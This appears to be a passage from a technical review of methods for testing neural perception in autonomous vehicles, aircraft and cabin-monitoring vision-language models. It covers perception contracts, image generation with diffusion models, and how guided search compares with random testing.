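The discarded conditions are a good place to look for failures. The aircraft left the boxes in eight of ten simulated landings under randomly chosen discarded conditions, and in none of 30 landings under the remaining conditions. Thirty landings without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, so the case for safety depends mostly on the proof.

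The proof has a gap, however, because it requires every estimate to meet the contract, while the contract only has to hold for 90% of them. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 estimates, or 1,000 each, and 98.6% met the contract, so a typical safe landing included about 14 violations. One of the 30 flights left the set of states that the algorithm had calculated as reachable, but it stayed inside the boxes.

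These violations also matter for fuzzing. The contract supplies a convenient margin,

m = r(x) − |estimate − c(x)|,

which falls steadily as the estimate moves away from the centre and has none of the artificial zeros of the lane-keeping trees. But the method of fitting the radius makes about one image in eleven a violation, so a fuzzer that collected images with m below zero would quickly fill up with harmless ones. A more useful target would be conditions that cause many violations in a row. The aircraft acts on each estimate for about a quarter of a second, too short for one bad estimate to do much, but a long run of them could pull it off its path.

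Li and colleagues also tried a larger set of starting positions, between 100 and 140 m up. After splitting the set five times and discarding conditions in eight rounds, the algorithm returned a counterexample, a set of starting positions from which all 30 simulated landings failed. The algorithm never discards the normal conditions, so landings from these positions should fail in good light too, and the counterexample doesn't show that low sun is dangerous. The evidence that glare is dangerous comes from the discarded conditions and the eight failed landings in them.

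### Drone racing in fog

The same study tested a drone that flies through a series of gates in the group's laboratory. Its state has 12 dimensions, which cover position, orientation and their rates of change. The group generated the images with its own simulator instead of AirSim or Gazebo. The simulator uses neural radiance fields, a technique that learns a place from photographs and can then draw it from new viewpoints. Fog ranged from 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy), and light from −1 (dark) to 0 (bright).

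The perception module is a particle filter. It keeps many guesses of the drone's position, moves them forward with each command and retains those that fit the new camera image. It has no information about the fog or the lighting. Because each estimate also depends on earlier images, a contract on the current state alone doesn't fully describe the module. Li and colleagues dealt with this by sampling images along the planned route, so the contract may not hold if the drone strays far from that route.

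The module was so sensitive to the conditions that the researchers lowered the target from 90% to 70% of estimates, which required 5,756 samples. After 23 rounds, the remaining conditions formed a rough ball around clear, bright air. All 20 simulated flights in those conditions stayed on course, and 93.6% of estimates met the contract. Outside them, 19 of 20 flights failed. The border between safe and unsafe conditions has a simpler shape than in the landing study, and random sampling would find failures here without guidance.

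### Requiring the aircraft to return to its path

The 2025 version by Li and colleagues replaces the boxes with a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far the system is from where it should be. The lane-keeping proof required a similar number not to grow. A Lyapunov perception contract requires V to shrink whenever the aircraft is outside a target region, for every estimate the contract accepts, so an aircraft that drifts off its path must come back.

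For the landing aircraft,

V = ½ (position error)² + 5 [(1 − cos roll error) + (1 − cos pitch error) + (1 − cos yaw error)].

The aircraft should stay within 3.6 m of its planned path, so the target region is V ≤ 6.48 (½ × 3.6²). V depends mostly on position, and a yaw error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) adds only 0.025. In this version the module estimates only the position, while gyroscopes and other onboard sensors measure the angles.

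To check the condition, the algorithm divides the possible states into small cells and uses the tool CROWN to calculate an upper bound on V's rate of change in each cell. If the bound isn't negative everywhere outside the target region, the algorithm discards environmental conditions and learns a new contract, as before. It no longer has to follow the aircraft's possible paths through the whole landing or split the starting states. The statistical gap remains, because the guarantee still requires every estimate to meet the contract, while the algorithm fits the contract to a chosen percentage of estimates.

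Li and colleagues applied the method to the Gazebo images and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light levels from 0.6 to 1 and added snow levels from 0 to 0.4. In both cases they found a set of conditions in which the aircraft returns to its path. The Google Earth test went beyond purely artificial scenery, although the snow and the changes in light were still artificial.

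### Using a contract to correct estimates

Discarding conditions such as fog does little to help a vehicle that is already in them. The correction method of Miao and colleagues, published in September 2026, lets the vehicle act more cautiously in those conditions. They tested it on cars in CARLA, not on aircraft. An earlier draft reported the same main results.

The method works backwards from an estimate to the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the module reports that the car in front is 20 m away and the possible true distances run from 14 to 22 m, the controller acts as if the distance were 14 m and brakes earlier. (These numbers are invented.)

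An earlier paper, *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), trained a network to output such a set as an ellipsoid. Training has to penalise large sets, because a set that contains every possible state is never wrong but is useless to the controller. Miao and colleagues instead used a Bayesian neural network, which gives a different output each time it runs, and took a collection of its outputs as the set. They trained it on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather.

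To choose one state from the set, they rank the states by risk, which rises as the car nears the vehicle in front or the lane's edge, or as its heading turns away from the road. Their safety proof assumes that a command safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This makes sense for braking but can fail for steering. If the set includes positions on both sides of the lane, a sharp right turn that saves a car at the left edge would push a car at the right edge out of the lane.

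The experiments covered three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, 54 combinations in total. With the true state instead of the estimates, all 54 drives were safe. With the perception module, only the nine in clear weather were. The 33 drives that the correction made safe were unevenly spread over the controllers:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
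|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not contain the true state, and on new data the sets missed it 8.8% of the time. But all three controllers used the same perception module and correction method, so some evidently tolerate such misses much better than others. Road shape also mattered, since seven of the 12 failures occurred on the left-hand curve.

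Miao and colleagues chose the five kinds of bad weather by hand and say that searching for such cases manually is slow and inefficient. They plan to use the reversed contract to infer which conditions could make the car unsafe. The network already learns to predict the weather along with the car's state, but the correction method ignores the weather predictions. A fuzzer could use them to decide which weather to render next.

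## Images without a simulator: edited photographs and diffusion models

Nearly all the tests so far took their images from simulators or games. These programs supply the ground truth with every image, but someone has to model the roads, cars and trees first, and the results don't look quite like photographs. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) points out that software that drives flawlessly in simulation can do worse on the road because the simulated camera images weren't realistic enough or the simulated vehicle moved differently from a real one. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) rates CARLA's photorealism as low and adds that CARLA can't produce snow.

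The visual gap between simulated and real images may now be small. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated the naturalness of 150 simulated road images at 3.89 on average and that of 150 real ones at 3.98. But a network can react to differences that people don't notice, and the paper acknowledges that its images may have a mild statistical bias.

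Some testers therefore edit photographs or let a neural network generate the images. Without a scene description, they need another source of ground truth.

### Adding cars to photographs

In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) kept the ground truth by altering each photograph and its label together. They tested perception modules that assign every pixel of a street photograph to a category such as road, car or person. The photographs came from Cityscapes, a public collection whose pixels people had labelled by hand, taking more than 90 minutes per image.

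The semSensFuzz method edits a Cityscapes photograph by adding a car, adding a person or recolouring a car. To add a car, it cuts one from a different Cityscapes photograph, pastes it at the same pixel position and marks those pixels as "car" in the label. Recolouring leaves the label unchanged because the pixels still show a car.

Before pasting a car, the program checks that the lower left corner of its bounding box will be on the road and that the car is about as bright as the area it will cover. The vanishing points of the two photographs must also be in the same quarter of the image, so that the perspective roughly matches. Many odd images still pass these checks. The program adds no shadows. It pasted one car over a person walking a dog, and when it turned a red car blue, the brake lights turned blue too.

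The group generated 50,000 images of each kind and ran five modules on all 150,000. The modules were the five best on the Cityscapes benchmark with public code and trained weights. For each image, the group measured how far the share of correctly labelled pixels fell compared with the unaltered photograph, and counted a drop of at least one percentage point as an inconsistency. They found 1,210 inconsistencies, or about one in every 620 runs. Added cars caused 877, added people 280 and new colours 53. In the examples they show in detail, the module mislabelled the object behind the new one. In one, a pasted car partly hid a lorry and the module labelled some of the lorry as a building, which lowered its share of correctly labelled pixels by 23.3 percentage points.

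The three researchers then inspected every image with a drop of at least 5 points, along with a tenth of the other images. They counted an image as a false alarm if any of them thought it could not have come from the real world.

| Module | False alarms, drop of 1–5 points | 5–10 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | none found |
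| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | none found |

For four of the five modules, false alarms were more common among the larger drops, so a developer who started with the worst results would have seen many impossible images. The group also trained a network on more than 48,000 images to filter these out, but the network only learned to distinguish edited photographs from originals.

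semSensFuzz is unguided. It picks photographs, objects and changes at random, and Woodlief and colleagues left the use of results as guidance to later work. The drop in correct pixels could serve as a score, but like precision and recall, it ignores how close an object is. The labels also contain categories and no distances, so they can't show whether a module breaks a contract expressed in metres.

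### From a traffic rule to a verdict

A diffusion model can produce a scene that no camera has recorded. It learns to remove noise from images, so it can start from pure noise and, guided by a text prompt, remove it step by step until a picture emerges. According to *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), earlier testers used diffusion models only to replace things like the background, which shouldn't affect the ground truth, to avoid having to derive it for a new image.

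In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) take the ground truth from the prompt. They write each requirement in the form "if a precondition holds in the image, the network shall meet a postcondition", then use the precondition as the prompt and the postcondition as the pass-or-fail test. One requirement, based on Virginia's law against following too closely, is that the network must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 m ahead in the same lane.

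The group made the requirement weaker than the law on purpose, so that every violation of the requirement would also break the law. Ten metres is meant to be shorter than the two- to four-second gap that Virginia's drivers should keep, and the network doesn't have to brake. (Below 18 km/h, two seconds cover less than 10 m, so the reasoning fails in slow traffic.)

The tested network turns a camera image directly into steering and acceleration. Since it reports no estimate, the requirement isn't a perception contract, but it has a similar form, a condition on pairs of ground truth and output. The test proceeds as follows:

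1. A program goes through 10,885 driving images and lists the objects in each with their relations, such as "in the same lane" or "between 4 and 7 m away".
2. It selects the images that meet the precondition. "Within 10 m" covers three distance bands: up to 4 m, 4 to 7 m and 7 to 10 m.
3. The group fine-tunes Flux, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, on the selected images, with the precondition as their caption. They train only a small set of added weights, which takes about 80 minutes on one graphics processor.
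4. They give the fine-tuned model the same precondition as a prompt and generate 1,000 images from different random noise.
5. They run the driving network on each image. If its acceleration output is above zero, the test fails.

The network accelerated on more than a tenth of the images. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 of these failures, found them all realistic, and judged that most showed a car close ahead, which is good evidence of a fault in the network.

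Without fine-tuning, Flux drew cars driving the wrong way and changed the height of the camera's view. The model was fine-tuned on driving images from the CARLA simulator and learned to imitate them, so its images are no closer to photographs than CARLA's. Once the model is trained, the test can run without a simulator.

The study covers 23 requirements for four collections of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), faces (CelebA-HQ), the CARLA drives and photographs of many kinds of object (ImageNet). One ImageNet requirement is that a classifier must label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements on the first three collections. On ImageNet, three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. In some of the ImageNet failures, the classifiers labelled a picture of a moth sitting on a daisy as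 a daisy, which isn't obviously wrong.

### When the image doesn't show what the prompt asked for

A car that a Scenic program places 8 m ahead will be at that distance, but a generated image may not match its prompt. RBT4DNN therefore trained a classifier for each term in the preconditions and used these classifiers to check the generated images. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time on average. They accepted 91.9% of the images from the first three collections, but only 82.3% of the driving images. The lowest acceptance rate was 65%, for scenes with the tested car in the leftmost lane and outside a junction. Nearly all the rejected images that were inspected did show such a scene, so the classifiers were probably too strict.

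The labels used to build the classifiers also contained errors. The group examined ten face photographs that people had labelled as showing eyeglasses and wavy hair but the classifiers had rejected. One face had no glasses, and four had no wavy hair.

One requirement was to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 m ahead in the same lane. About 11% of the tests for it failed. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 of these failures and found a vehicle within 10 m in every one, so the network was right not to accelerate and the images were wrong. They suspect that Flux hadn't learned the exact distance, and note that people would also struggle to tell 9.5 m from 10.5 m.

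They then removed all training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 m ahead and fine-tuned Flux again. Only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that was also a false alarm. But without those images, the tests may no longer cover a car 20 m ahead, where a network might well brake for no reason.

The published false-positive rates, all below 11.5%, hide how bad this case was. They give false alarms as a share of all tests, whereas a developer who investigates failures needs their share among the failures. Let a be the share of images that don't show the precondition, b the network's failure rate on those images and c its failure rate on the correct ones. The share of failures that are false alarms is

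ab / (ab + (1 − a)c).

Suppose 8% of the images are wrong and the network fails on half of them (both numbers are invented).

| Failure rate on correct images | False alarms among the failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

As the network improves, a larger share of its apparent failures come from errors in the image generator's output. This method is therefore good at exposing a poor network but much less useful for finding rare faults in a good one.

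A test can also fail because the requirement is flawed, even if the image is correct. The network often broke the rule to slow down for a red or yellow light. The failing images did show such lights, but far down the road, so the group suggests limiting the rule to lights within 25 m.

Older generators were worse at preserving labels. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to assess images from five test generators. One generator was supposed to produce house numbers showing a 5 that a classifier misread. People recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. Automated validity checks agreed with people 78% of the time, but they only tested whether an image resembled the training data, so a clear picture of the wrong digit could pass.

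### Changing what shouldn't matter

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from images on which the network already meets the requirement. Its tool, SeFaR, edits features that the requirement doesn't mention. For the rule about the car within 10 m, these include that car's colour and type, but not its distance or lane.

The tester arranges the features in trees. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, type branches into truck, bus and saloon, and colour branches into black, green and blue. Each branch can have an open slot for features that nobody thought of. The search then goes down the trees in rounds:

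- An image-editing model alters one feature and has instructions to leave everything else alone. With 100 starting images and ten edits of each, a feature gets 1,000 tests.
- The driving network runs on the edited images.
- For each failure, a vision-language model (which answers questions about images in words) compares the image before and after the edit and lists the differences.
- A clustering program groups descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue". The most common groups become the features for the next round, and SeFaR drops or postpones features that caused few or no failures.

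For the 10 m rule, the first round replaced the whole vehicle in front, and the comparison suggested that colour and type mattered. The next round varied colour and type separately and identified teal, a colour that wasn't in the original tree.

The listed differences are only clues, because a change that is common among failing images may be just as common among passing ones. In one analysis, the blue group covered 69% of the image pairs, but when SeFaR changed only the colour, the network failed 11.3% of the tests with blue and 39.7% with green. Edits that change one feature at a time are therefore much better evidence of a cause than the descriptions.

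Changing the vehicle to a truck led to failures in 10.5% of tests. Making it a green truck led to failures in 25.5%, fewer than changing only the color to green. Mozumder and colleagues found that combined changes amplify failures, and the rate did rise for the rule against steering left in the leftmost lane. New lighting led to failures in 29.1% of those tests, a changed traffic-light pole in 26.7%, and both together in 51.3%, which is close to the 48% expected if the two changes caused failures independently.

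Editing the whole background had the most dramatic effects:

| What the network must do | Failures after background edits |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at a green light with no car close ahead | 63.7% |
| Not steer left from the leftmost lane | 90.3% |
| Not steer left with a car close on the left | 85.6% |
| Not accelerate with a car close ahead | none |
| Slow down for a red or yellow light | none |
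| Not steer right (two requirements) | none |

A single shift in the network's output, towards slowing down and steering left, would produce all seven results. If that happened, the lack of failures on four of the requirements is weak evidence of robustness, because the network met them by accident.

The editing model may also have caused some of the shift. The driving network learned from CARLA images, and an editor trained on other pictures may alter the look of the whole image. A simple control would pass the images through the editor with an instruction to change nothing and count how many then fail.

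The group also tested networks for a NASA test rover and for Mars. Too few of the test rover's photographs met the preconditions, so the group trained generators to produce images that did, as it had for the driving scenes. Only the Mars tests started from real photographs. The network had to detect big rocks in them, and it failed in 2.4% of images with an added dust storm but in none with strong winds or glare from the sun.

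### Judging images with other models

Classifiers and a vision-language model labeled 93.4% of SeFaR's images as still meeting their preconditions. The rate was 99.7% for Mars and 91.3% for the drives. The group inspected samples with low scores and concluded that the classifiers had again rejected images that were fine.

These rates support the finding about green cars better than the one about blue cars. If 8.7% of the images with a green car ahead broke the precondition, they could account for at most 22% of the failures, so most of the effect of green would remain. For blue, the same 8.7% could account for 77% of the failures. The actual share is probably much lower, but the green-light case in RBT4DNN shows that images that break the precondition can make up all the failures in a sample. Determining the actual share requires the match rate among the failing images rather than the average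 over all images.

The judges aren't independent of the images either. For the drives, RBT4DNN's fine-tuned generators supplied the starting images. The classifiers that checked the edits came from the same project and relied on the same labels. If those labels place a car at 9 m when it is 11 m away, the generator and the classifier both learn the error. Agreement between them shows that the image fits the labels, but it doesn't establish that the car is within 10 m.

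Edited and generated images also have errors that a list of yes-or-no questions won't catch. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports objects in the wrong place or facing the wrong way, and pedestrians that didn't match the requested conditions. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines language and diffusion models to edit images, human evaluators considered 82.7% of the misclassified images still valid, so about one in six apparent failures is in doubt.

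### Sampling and steering

RBT4DNN and semSensFuzz both sample images without using earlier test results to choose the next one. RBT4DNN's prompt restricts its images to those that meet the precondition. SeFaR uses earlier results, but only to choose which features to edit next, and it edits each feature at random. It records whether a test passed or failed but not by how much. For the 10 m rule, the network's acceleration output with its sign reversed would serve as that margin.

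*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that steers the generator much more directly. HyNeA generates an image, runs the tested network on it and calculates how to adjust the generator so that the network's output moves towards a chosen wrong answer. The score also penalises large changes to the image. The calculation needs access to the tested network's internals, so HyNeA can't test a supplier's sealed module.

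HyNeA was tested on YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, with generated road scenes. It needed about six detector runs per test case, compared with 232 for GIFTbench, a search that recombines and mutates the inputs of a diffusion model. The time saving was smaller (113 seconds instead of 175) because each adjustment takes a lot of computation. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) also uses the tested model's output. It changes one internal feature of the generator at a time, and a vision-language model then names what changed in the picture.

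Steering makes label errors more dangerous. If the generator paints over a car, the detector stops reporting it, and the search counts this as a detector error. Because the search rewards such errors, it will favour these images unless something penalises them. In a small survey by Weissl and colleagues, people judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet pictures still showed the original object, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for another guided method. The survey didn't cover the road scenes, where a missing car matters most.

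*VLTest* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, filters out variants likely to change the right answer before the tested model runs, so the model's mistakes don't affect which images count as valid. The filter can still make mistakes. People can also check the failures by hand. Woodlief and colleagues needed a few seconds per image, and at five seconds each, checking 1,000 failures would take under an hour and a half. A person can see whether a car has vanished or a light is red, but can't reliably tell whether a car is 9.5 or 10.5 m away. The tester still needs images with measured distances, from a simulator or from sensors on a real car, if the contract sets limits that fine.

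## Vision-language models in cars: guided search compared with random scenes

A renderer makes the ground truth exact again, because the program that draws a suitcase also sets its position. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) render the inside of a car to test vision-language models that take a camera image of the cabin and report, for example, whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or holding a phone. European law and the Euro NCAP safety ratings increasingly require cars to monitor their drivers. The tool, ISU-Test, searches for cabin scenes that a model describes incorrectly. Sorokin and colleagues also tested the same systems on random scenes to measure how much the guidance helped.

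### The cabin and the score

| Part of the scene | What varies |
|---|---|
| Driver | gender, happy or serious face, four heights, four weights, black or white T-shirt, belt on or off, no phone or a phone in one of ten positions |
| Child seat | present or not, occupied or empty, facing forwards or backwards |
| Suitcase | present or not, on the passenger seat or in the back, yellow or dark grey, angle |
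| Small objects | a phone, a cola bottle and a cola can, each present or not |
| Light | cabin lights on or off, three levels of light outside |

With the suitcase's angle fixed, these choices give about 3.4 million combinations, some of them impossible, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place. Most question-answering runs rendered around 500 to 600 scenes.

In the main test, the model gets the image with a list of questions and permitted answers. ISU-Test compares 12 of its answers with the scene description and adds up the weights of the correct ones:

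F = Σ wᵢ · [1 if answer i is correct, otherwise 0]

The driver's gender, the driver's expression, the bottle and the can each have a weight of 0.05. The other eight answers, which cover the phones, the belt, the suitcase and the child seat, each have a weight of 0.10, so a perfect report scores 1. The published formula also divides by the number of features, but the published thresholds make sense only without that step. Experts at BMW helped choose the weights.

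The search is a genetic algorithm that starts with random scenes, keeps those with low scores, and makes new ones by changing single features or swapping features between two scenes. For example, a model might overlook the half-hidden suitcase in one scene and misjudge the direction of the child seat in another, so each scene scores 0.9. Swapping features can combine that suitcase and that child seat in one scene, which scores 0.8 if the model makes both mistakes. A second objective rewards scenes that differ from earlier ones, and the algorithm replaces exact duplicates with random scenes.

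### Guided and random scenes

The tests covered five systems from 2025: GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the small open model MoonDream2, and two versions of a BMW prototype. The table shows the share of scenes that failed under a strict rule, which counts any wrong answer as a failure, and a relaxed rule, which requires wrong answers worth at least 0.2.

| System | Strict, guided | Strict, random | Relaxed, guided | Relaxed, random |
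|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, a failure rate up to ten times higher with guided search than with random scenes, comes from Gemini under the relaxed rule. Under the strict rule, Gemini's rate was 1.6 times higher. The gap is probably wider under the relaxed rule because random scenes rarely cause two serious mistakes at once, while the genetic algorithm can combine scenes that cause one each. MoonDream2 failed on every scene under both rules, so guided search could not raise its failure rate.

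The other headline figure, 3.6 times the coverage, comes from a second test in which the models described the scene in free text. Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failing scenes into groups of similar images and counted how many groups each method reached. With Gemini, the guided search reached 86% of them and random scenes 24%. But the guided search also ran more tests, 167 on average compared with 113, and found roughly three to seven times as many failures, depending on the threshold. Having more failures may explain much of the difference in coverage. When the models answered fixed questions, random scenes produced many failures and reached nearly every group too.

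The free-text scores are also less reliable. ISU-Test generates a reference description from a template, then measures how similar the model's wording is to it. Sorokin and colleagues say one low-scoring description omits the seat belt, although it contains the words "buckled into the driver's seat".

### How close the score comes to a contract

Like a perception contract, ISU-Test's rule is a condition on pairs of ground truth and estimate, but it isn't derived from what the car does with the answers. The strict rule tolerates no errors, so a model fails if it mistakes a smiling driver for a serious one. That was GPT-5-Chat's most common error, making up 43% of its errors in the guided search and 48% in random scenes.

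The relaxed rule is too lenient. A model that misses an unfastened belt but gets everything else right scores 0.9 and passes. It would score the same if it got only the driver's gender and expression wrong. Opposite mistakes also get the same score. If a belt warning relied on the model, reporting an unfastened belt as fastened would silence the warning, while the opposite mistake would only cause a false alarm. A contract for that warning would forbid the first error whatever the other eleven answers were.

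Another weakness of the score as a guide for the search is that it changes only when an answer changes. A scene where the model narrowly favours "fastened" over "unfastened" scores the same as one where it strongly favours "fastened", so the search can't detect a near miss on a single question.

To check the renderings, the group rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car, with three people as drivers and a doll as the baby. For 89% of the answers, the lighter BMW version was either right on both the rendering and the real image or wrong on both. With 12 answers per scene, that leaves about 1.3 mismatches per scene, and a single wrong answer fails the strict rule. The 89% includes the many answers that were right both times, so it doesn't show how often failures recurred. Mismatches were common with suitcases partly hidden by the front seats and with black belts on black shirts.

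### Margins, coverage and chance on equal budgets

Wen and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly. For each of nine task-system pairs, every method started from the same 20 correctly solved inputs, used the same kinds of edits and had 256 tests per input. The methods differed only in how they chose the next eight images to alter. The group repeated the experiment ten times.

In one pairing, the system answers questions about images of computer-drawn arrangements of coloured shapes. The edits change the brightness, contrast or colour temperature, or add noise, none of which affects the correct answer.

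| What chose the next images | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|
| All five of the group's scores | 12.68% |
| The margin alone | 12.56% |
| TensorFuzz | 1.91% |
| DLFuzz | 1.31% |
| Random choice | 1.13% |
| NSGen | 0.39% |
| DeepHunter | 0.18% |
| CriticalFuzz | 0.14% |

The five fuzzers, which the group adapted to these systems, follow the network's internal activity. Three of them did worse than random choice here. Over all nine pairings, the five beat random choice in 24 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 on handwritten sums but only 3 of 15 on Sudoku. The margin accounts for nearly all of the gain in the table.

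The elevenfold gain overstates how many different failures the guided search found. A failing image can remain among the eight that the fuzzer alters, and images made from it are likely to fail in the same way. Over all pairings, the best version of the guided search produced 2.7 times as many failures as TensorFuzz. When the group counted each combination of starting input and wrong answer only once, the ratio fell to 1.9. They published no such count for random choice. Random choice needed only 8% more tests than the best version to reach its first failure, but this understates the difference because the group recorded searches that found no failure as 256 tests.

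Counting repeats of the same failure can also make one guided search look better than another. *DreamTest* (2026) tests driving software with a surrogate model that predicts which tests will fail. On the simulated track DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm found an average of 3.8 new failures per run but only 1.1 kinds of failure, because small changes kept reproducing the same crash. Ranking candidate tests by predicted failure instead found an average of 12.2 failures of 4.8 kinds.

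Vekariya and colleagues compared 84 settings for coverage-guided fuzzing, combining seven coverage measures, three rules for choosing seeds and four image collections. All 84 used coverage to choose images, so the study can't show whether coverage helps. Some results suggest that the choice of coverage measure hardly matters. On CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 kinds of object, fuzzing guided by distance from the class centre reached 79.8% of the sections counted by the k-section measure, compared with 75.8% for fuzzing guided by the k-section measure itself. The seed rule mattered much more. Retraining the CIFAR-100 network on images found with TensorFuzz's seed rule lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 43 points, while retraining it on images found with the capped rule raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

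Two methods can take different amounts of time to run the same number of tests. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) process many images at once. They report up to 40 times as many tests per second as a one-at-a-time fuzzer, and up to four times as many violations in the same time. Much of the gain in violations may come from speed rather than from better choices of tests. In the timings of Wen and colleagues, guided search kept its advantage after its extra running time was counted. Random choice took 29% less time for the same number of tests but found only a fifth as many failures per second.

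### An advantage that vanished

Random testing can also look bad because of how experimenters count collisions. A 2023 method called MORLOT appeared to beat random testing clearly in CARLA. MORLOT controls another car, a pedestrian and the weather during the drive, and learns from rewards which actions endanger the tested car. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment and noticed that the two methods recorded collisions differently. MORLOT used the simulator's collision sensor, while random testing recorded a collision only if the computed distance between the objects reached zero. In most of the collisions that the sensor detected, that distance stayed slightly above zero.

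| Route | MORLOT | Random, original counting | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

The numbers are violations per four-hour run, averaged over 20 runs. When violations were counted the same way for both methods, the two were statistically indistinguishable. MORLOT had hardly learned anything because each state it stored consisted of 19 exact measurements, so it almost never encountered the same state twice.

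Giamattei and colleagues then built a learner that could generalise between similar states. It caused about twice as many collisions with the car in front as random testing did on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer than random testing on the left turn, where it learned to bring the cars close together without crashing.

ISU-Test's guided search optimises both the score and the variety of scenes, while its random baseline optimises neither, so comparing them doesn't show how much each contributes. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which tests robot-control models, also includes adaptive random testing, which spreads scenes out without learning from failures. Adding this baseline to ISU-Test would show how much of the gain comes from the score.

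### Language models that choose the tests

A search algorithm normally starts with no information about what its inputs mean. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the search algorithm with a language model. The prompt contains the property in temporal logic, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent attempts, each with its margin and the time at which that margin was smallest. The model proposes one input, a simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

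The tests used 21 properties from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for falsification tools. GPT-5-mini ranked first or joint first on 14 of them. On six, its first simulation was a counterexample in all ten runs. One of the six requires a car to stay below a speed of 120. The group inspected a smaller open model's reasoning on this property, which was simply that full throttle and no braking would break the limit.

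Much of this success comes from the input names. When the prompt neither named the inputs nor stated the property, the smaller GPT-5-nano needed an average of 25.2 simulations for the speed limit and failed in one run of ten. When the prompt included both the names and the property, it needed an average of 1.4 and always succeeded. Knowledge helped less with properties about gears, where the margin stays the same over large regions. On one property of a neural-network controller, GPT-5-mini succeeded in only one run of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, with an average of 38.6 simulations. To save money, the group limited the language model to 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the other methods, so the model might have done better with a higher limit.

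Random sampling did better than its reputation suggests, finding a counterexample in every run for 12 of the 21 properties. On one of them, it needed an average of 28.5 simulations, compared with 31.4 for the best competition tool.

None of these tests involved images. The method might suit a car cabin, because a language model could guess from the names alone that a black seat belt is hard to see on a black shirt. *FuzzingRL* (2026) tests vision-language models with a language model that writes difficult questions about images rather than choosing scenes.

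### When guidance is worth its cost

If each run fails independently with probability p, random sampling needs 1/p runs on average to find the first failure. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, it needs about 3/p runs when p is small. The table assumes 30-second runs, one after another.

| Failure rate | Average runs to first failure | Average time | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
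| 45% | 2.2 | 67 seconds | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 minutes | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8 hours | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 35 days | 300,000 |

The first row is roughly the original TaxiNet, where no search can save much time. GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per proposal in one set of tests. With a 30-second simulation, each attempt would take 112 seconds, so even a correct first guess would be slower than random sampling's average of 67 seconds. In the last row, the same language model would be faster than random sampling if it needed fewer than about 27,000 attempts. Random sampling can narrow the gap with more computers, since its runs don't depend on each other. A hundred simulators would cut random sampling's 35 days to about eight hours.

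At the other extreme, *VLAMotor* (2026) reports failure rates above 88% on every task in its tests of robot-control models. When failures are that common, a tester gains more from finding different kinds of failure than from finding more failures.

The best evidence on rare failures comes from ARCH-COMP. For six of the 21 properties, random sampling found no counterexample in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. FReaK, which learns a simpler model of the system and searches that model, found one in every run for all six, with averages ranging from 1 to 192 simulations depending on the property. Guided search can therefore find failures that random sampling would probably miss for a long time, at least in control systems whose inputs are a few smooth signals.

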